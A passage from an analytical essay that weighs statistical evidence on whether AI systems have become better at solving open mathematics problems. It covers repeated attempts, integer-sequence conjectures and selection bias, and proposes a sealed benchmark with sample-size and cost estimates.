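The repeated attempts are much better evidence. Outside the benchmark run, GPT-6 Astra made five more attempts on problem 74 and three on problem 126, and all eight succeeded. The other four models had each failed once on each problem. If all five models were equally likely to solve problem 74, the chance that all five successes in these nine attempts would belong to GPT-6 Astra is 1 in 126. For problem 126, with three successes in seven attempts, it is 1 in 35. The chance of both is about 1 in 4,400.

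These odds compare GPT-6 Astra with the other four models as a group. Against any one of them alone, with a single failure on each problem, the chance is 1 in 24. The later attempts also had larger budgets, but this probably made little difference, since all eight successes cost less than $300. Changes to the software may have helped.

The repeats also show that GPT-6 Astra did not solve these two conjectures merely by trying many and getting lucky. If it had a 3% chance on every conjecture, it would almost never solve the same one six times in a row. Luck could much more easily explain its results on problems 548 and 571, each of which it solved in one of three attempts.

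However, the way the list was chosen favors newer models. People had been using AI on the problems on Bloom's website for months before he chose the 68 conjectures from those still open, so any that an older public model could easily solve had probably been solved already. This may partly explain the older models' scores of zero, which therefore don't show how those models would have done on equally important problems that nobody had yet given to AI.

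### How well the three claims hold up

The hardest problems that AI systems solve are almost certainly harder than before. People can reasonably disagree about whether, say, the September problem in the 2026 sequence was harder than the one in May, because neighboring problems don't share a difficulty scale. But any plausible measure would rank the last problem in the sequence above the first ones. In Litt's view, a strong student could have solved the early problems in a couple of hours, whereas generations of mathematicians had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

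Human guidance and spending also changed, which complicates the comparison. Leaving out the proof that Alpöge guided doesn't reverse the result. The October release includes the Boone–Higman conjecture, which both Wilton and Wu single out among the important problems of their field, and most of the release's results came from one prompt. It is uncertain how much of the rise came from better systems and how much from trying more problems with larger budgets.

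The best evidence on the solve rate comes from the 492 integer-sequence conjectures. Tsoukalas and colleagues' agent proved 44 of them, and Claude Opus 4.8 later resolved 147. Even if the two systems had no successes in common, the chance of equally good systems splitting the 191 successes this unevenly would be far below one in a billion. Copying can't explain the increase either, because even if Opus 4.8 had learned all 44 earlier proofs, it would still have resolved 103 other conjectures.

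The two systems had different software and budgets, which may account for part of the increase. But Adamczewski found that giving models more elaborate software or a library of papers made no difference to their accuracy on these conjectures, so most of the improvement probably came from the underlying model.

First Proof gives weaker evidence in the same direction. The Sociable reports that when the organizers tried the first ten problems on public AI systems, experts judged only two of the proofs correct. In the second round, seven of ten problems received a passing solution. If the true pass rates were the same, a difference this large would occur about 7% of the time. The two rounds also used different problems, so differences in difficulty could explain some of the change, although the organizers had removed two problems from the second round because they were too easy for AI.

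There is little evidence that the solve rate on famous problems has risen. GPT-6 Astra's repeated successes cover only two conjectures. Wu had tried many times to use ChatGPT to settle whether Thompson's group F is amenable, a question in group theory, before OpenAI's internal model solved it. This comparison was uncontrolled, and Wu suspected that the earlier attempts had used too old a model or too few tokens. Newer systems probably also solve more of the hard problems, but nobody has shown this using a fixed list of problems and a fixed budget.

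The claim that the typical solved problem has become harder has the least support. The typical announced problem has become more important. Bloom considers many of the Erdős problems that AI solved earlier to be obscure, whereas 90 of the 372 October problems come from ProofAtlas's top 500, and by djbinder's count, AI reached many of the most-discussed problems in mathematics within six months. But more important problems aren't necessarily harder, and OpenAI decided which problems to try. The announced results are also a small and unusual part of what AI solves. If thousands of researchers now use AI to settle minor questions in their own papers, most of those solutions will never be listed, and the typical solved problem may have become easier.

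### A test for the solve rate

A direct test would give an older model and a newer one the same hard problems. If the problems are still open on the day of the test, they have no published solutions, but the test is biased against the older model because earlier AI attempts have already solved the ones that older models could solve. A list of problems from an earlier date avoids this bias, but the newer model's training data may include some of the solutions.

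TCS500, the list by Koucký and Rozhoň, partly addresses this problem because it keeps solved problems and dates their solutions. Researchers could compare any two models using only problems whose solutions appeared after both models' training data ended. The models would have to work without internet access, so researchers could not use the setup with web search that Epoch AI used when it launched its collection of open problems in July. TCS500 covers 35 areas of theoretical computer science, but referees would have to check any proof that lacked a Lean version.

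A sealed collection of problems would be better. Mathematicians would contribute several hundred unsolved questions from their own research, without posting them online or trying them on AI. Before the first test, other specialists would estimate how long each question would take to solve and state it in Lean. Each year, the organizers would draw questions at random, give them to the newest model and to the same older model, and publish the results. Drawing at random would keep the average difficulty the same from year to year, apart from chance, so the test would not need a difficulty scale. The AI companies would have to agree not to train on the questions, and the older model would have to remain available.

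The number of questions needed depends on how large an improvement the test should detect. Suppose the newer model solves 10% of the questions and the older one solves 3%, all of which the newer model also solves. The models would differ on 7% of the questions. To have a 90% chance of seeing at least the six differences that a paired test requires, the organizers would have to draw about 130 questions. At $300 per attempt, running both models would cost about $78,000, roughly a third of the cost of the extra attempts in FME.

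If the newer model solved only 3% and the older one none, as in FME, the test would need about 310 questions and cost about $186,000. In either case, the organizers should report results separately for questions that specialists expected to take days and those expected to take months, because an improvement on the short questions alone would repeat what the integer-sequence conjectures have already shown.
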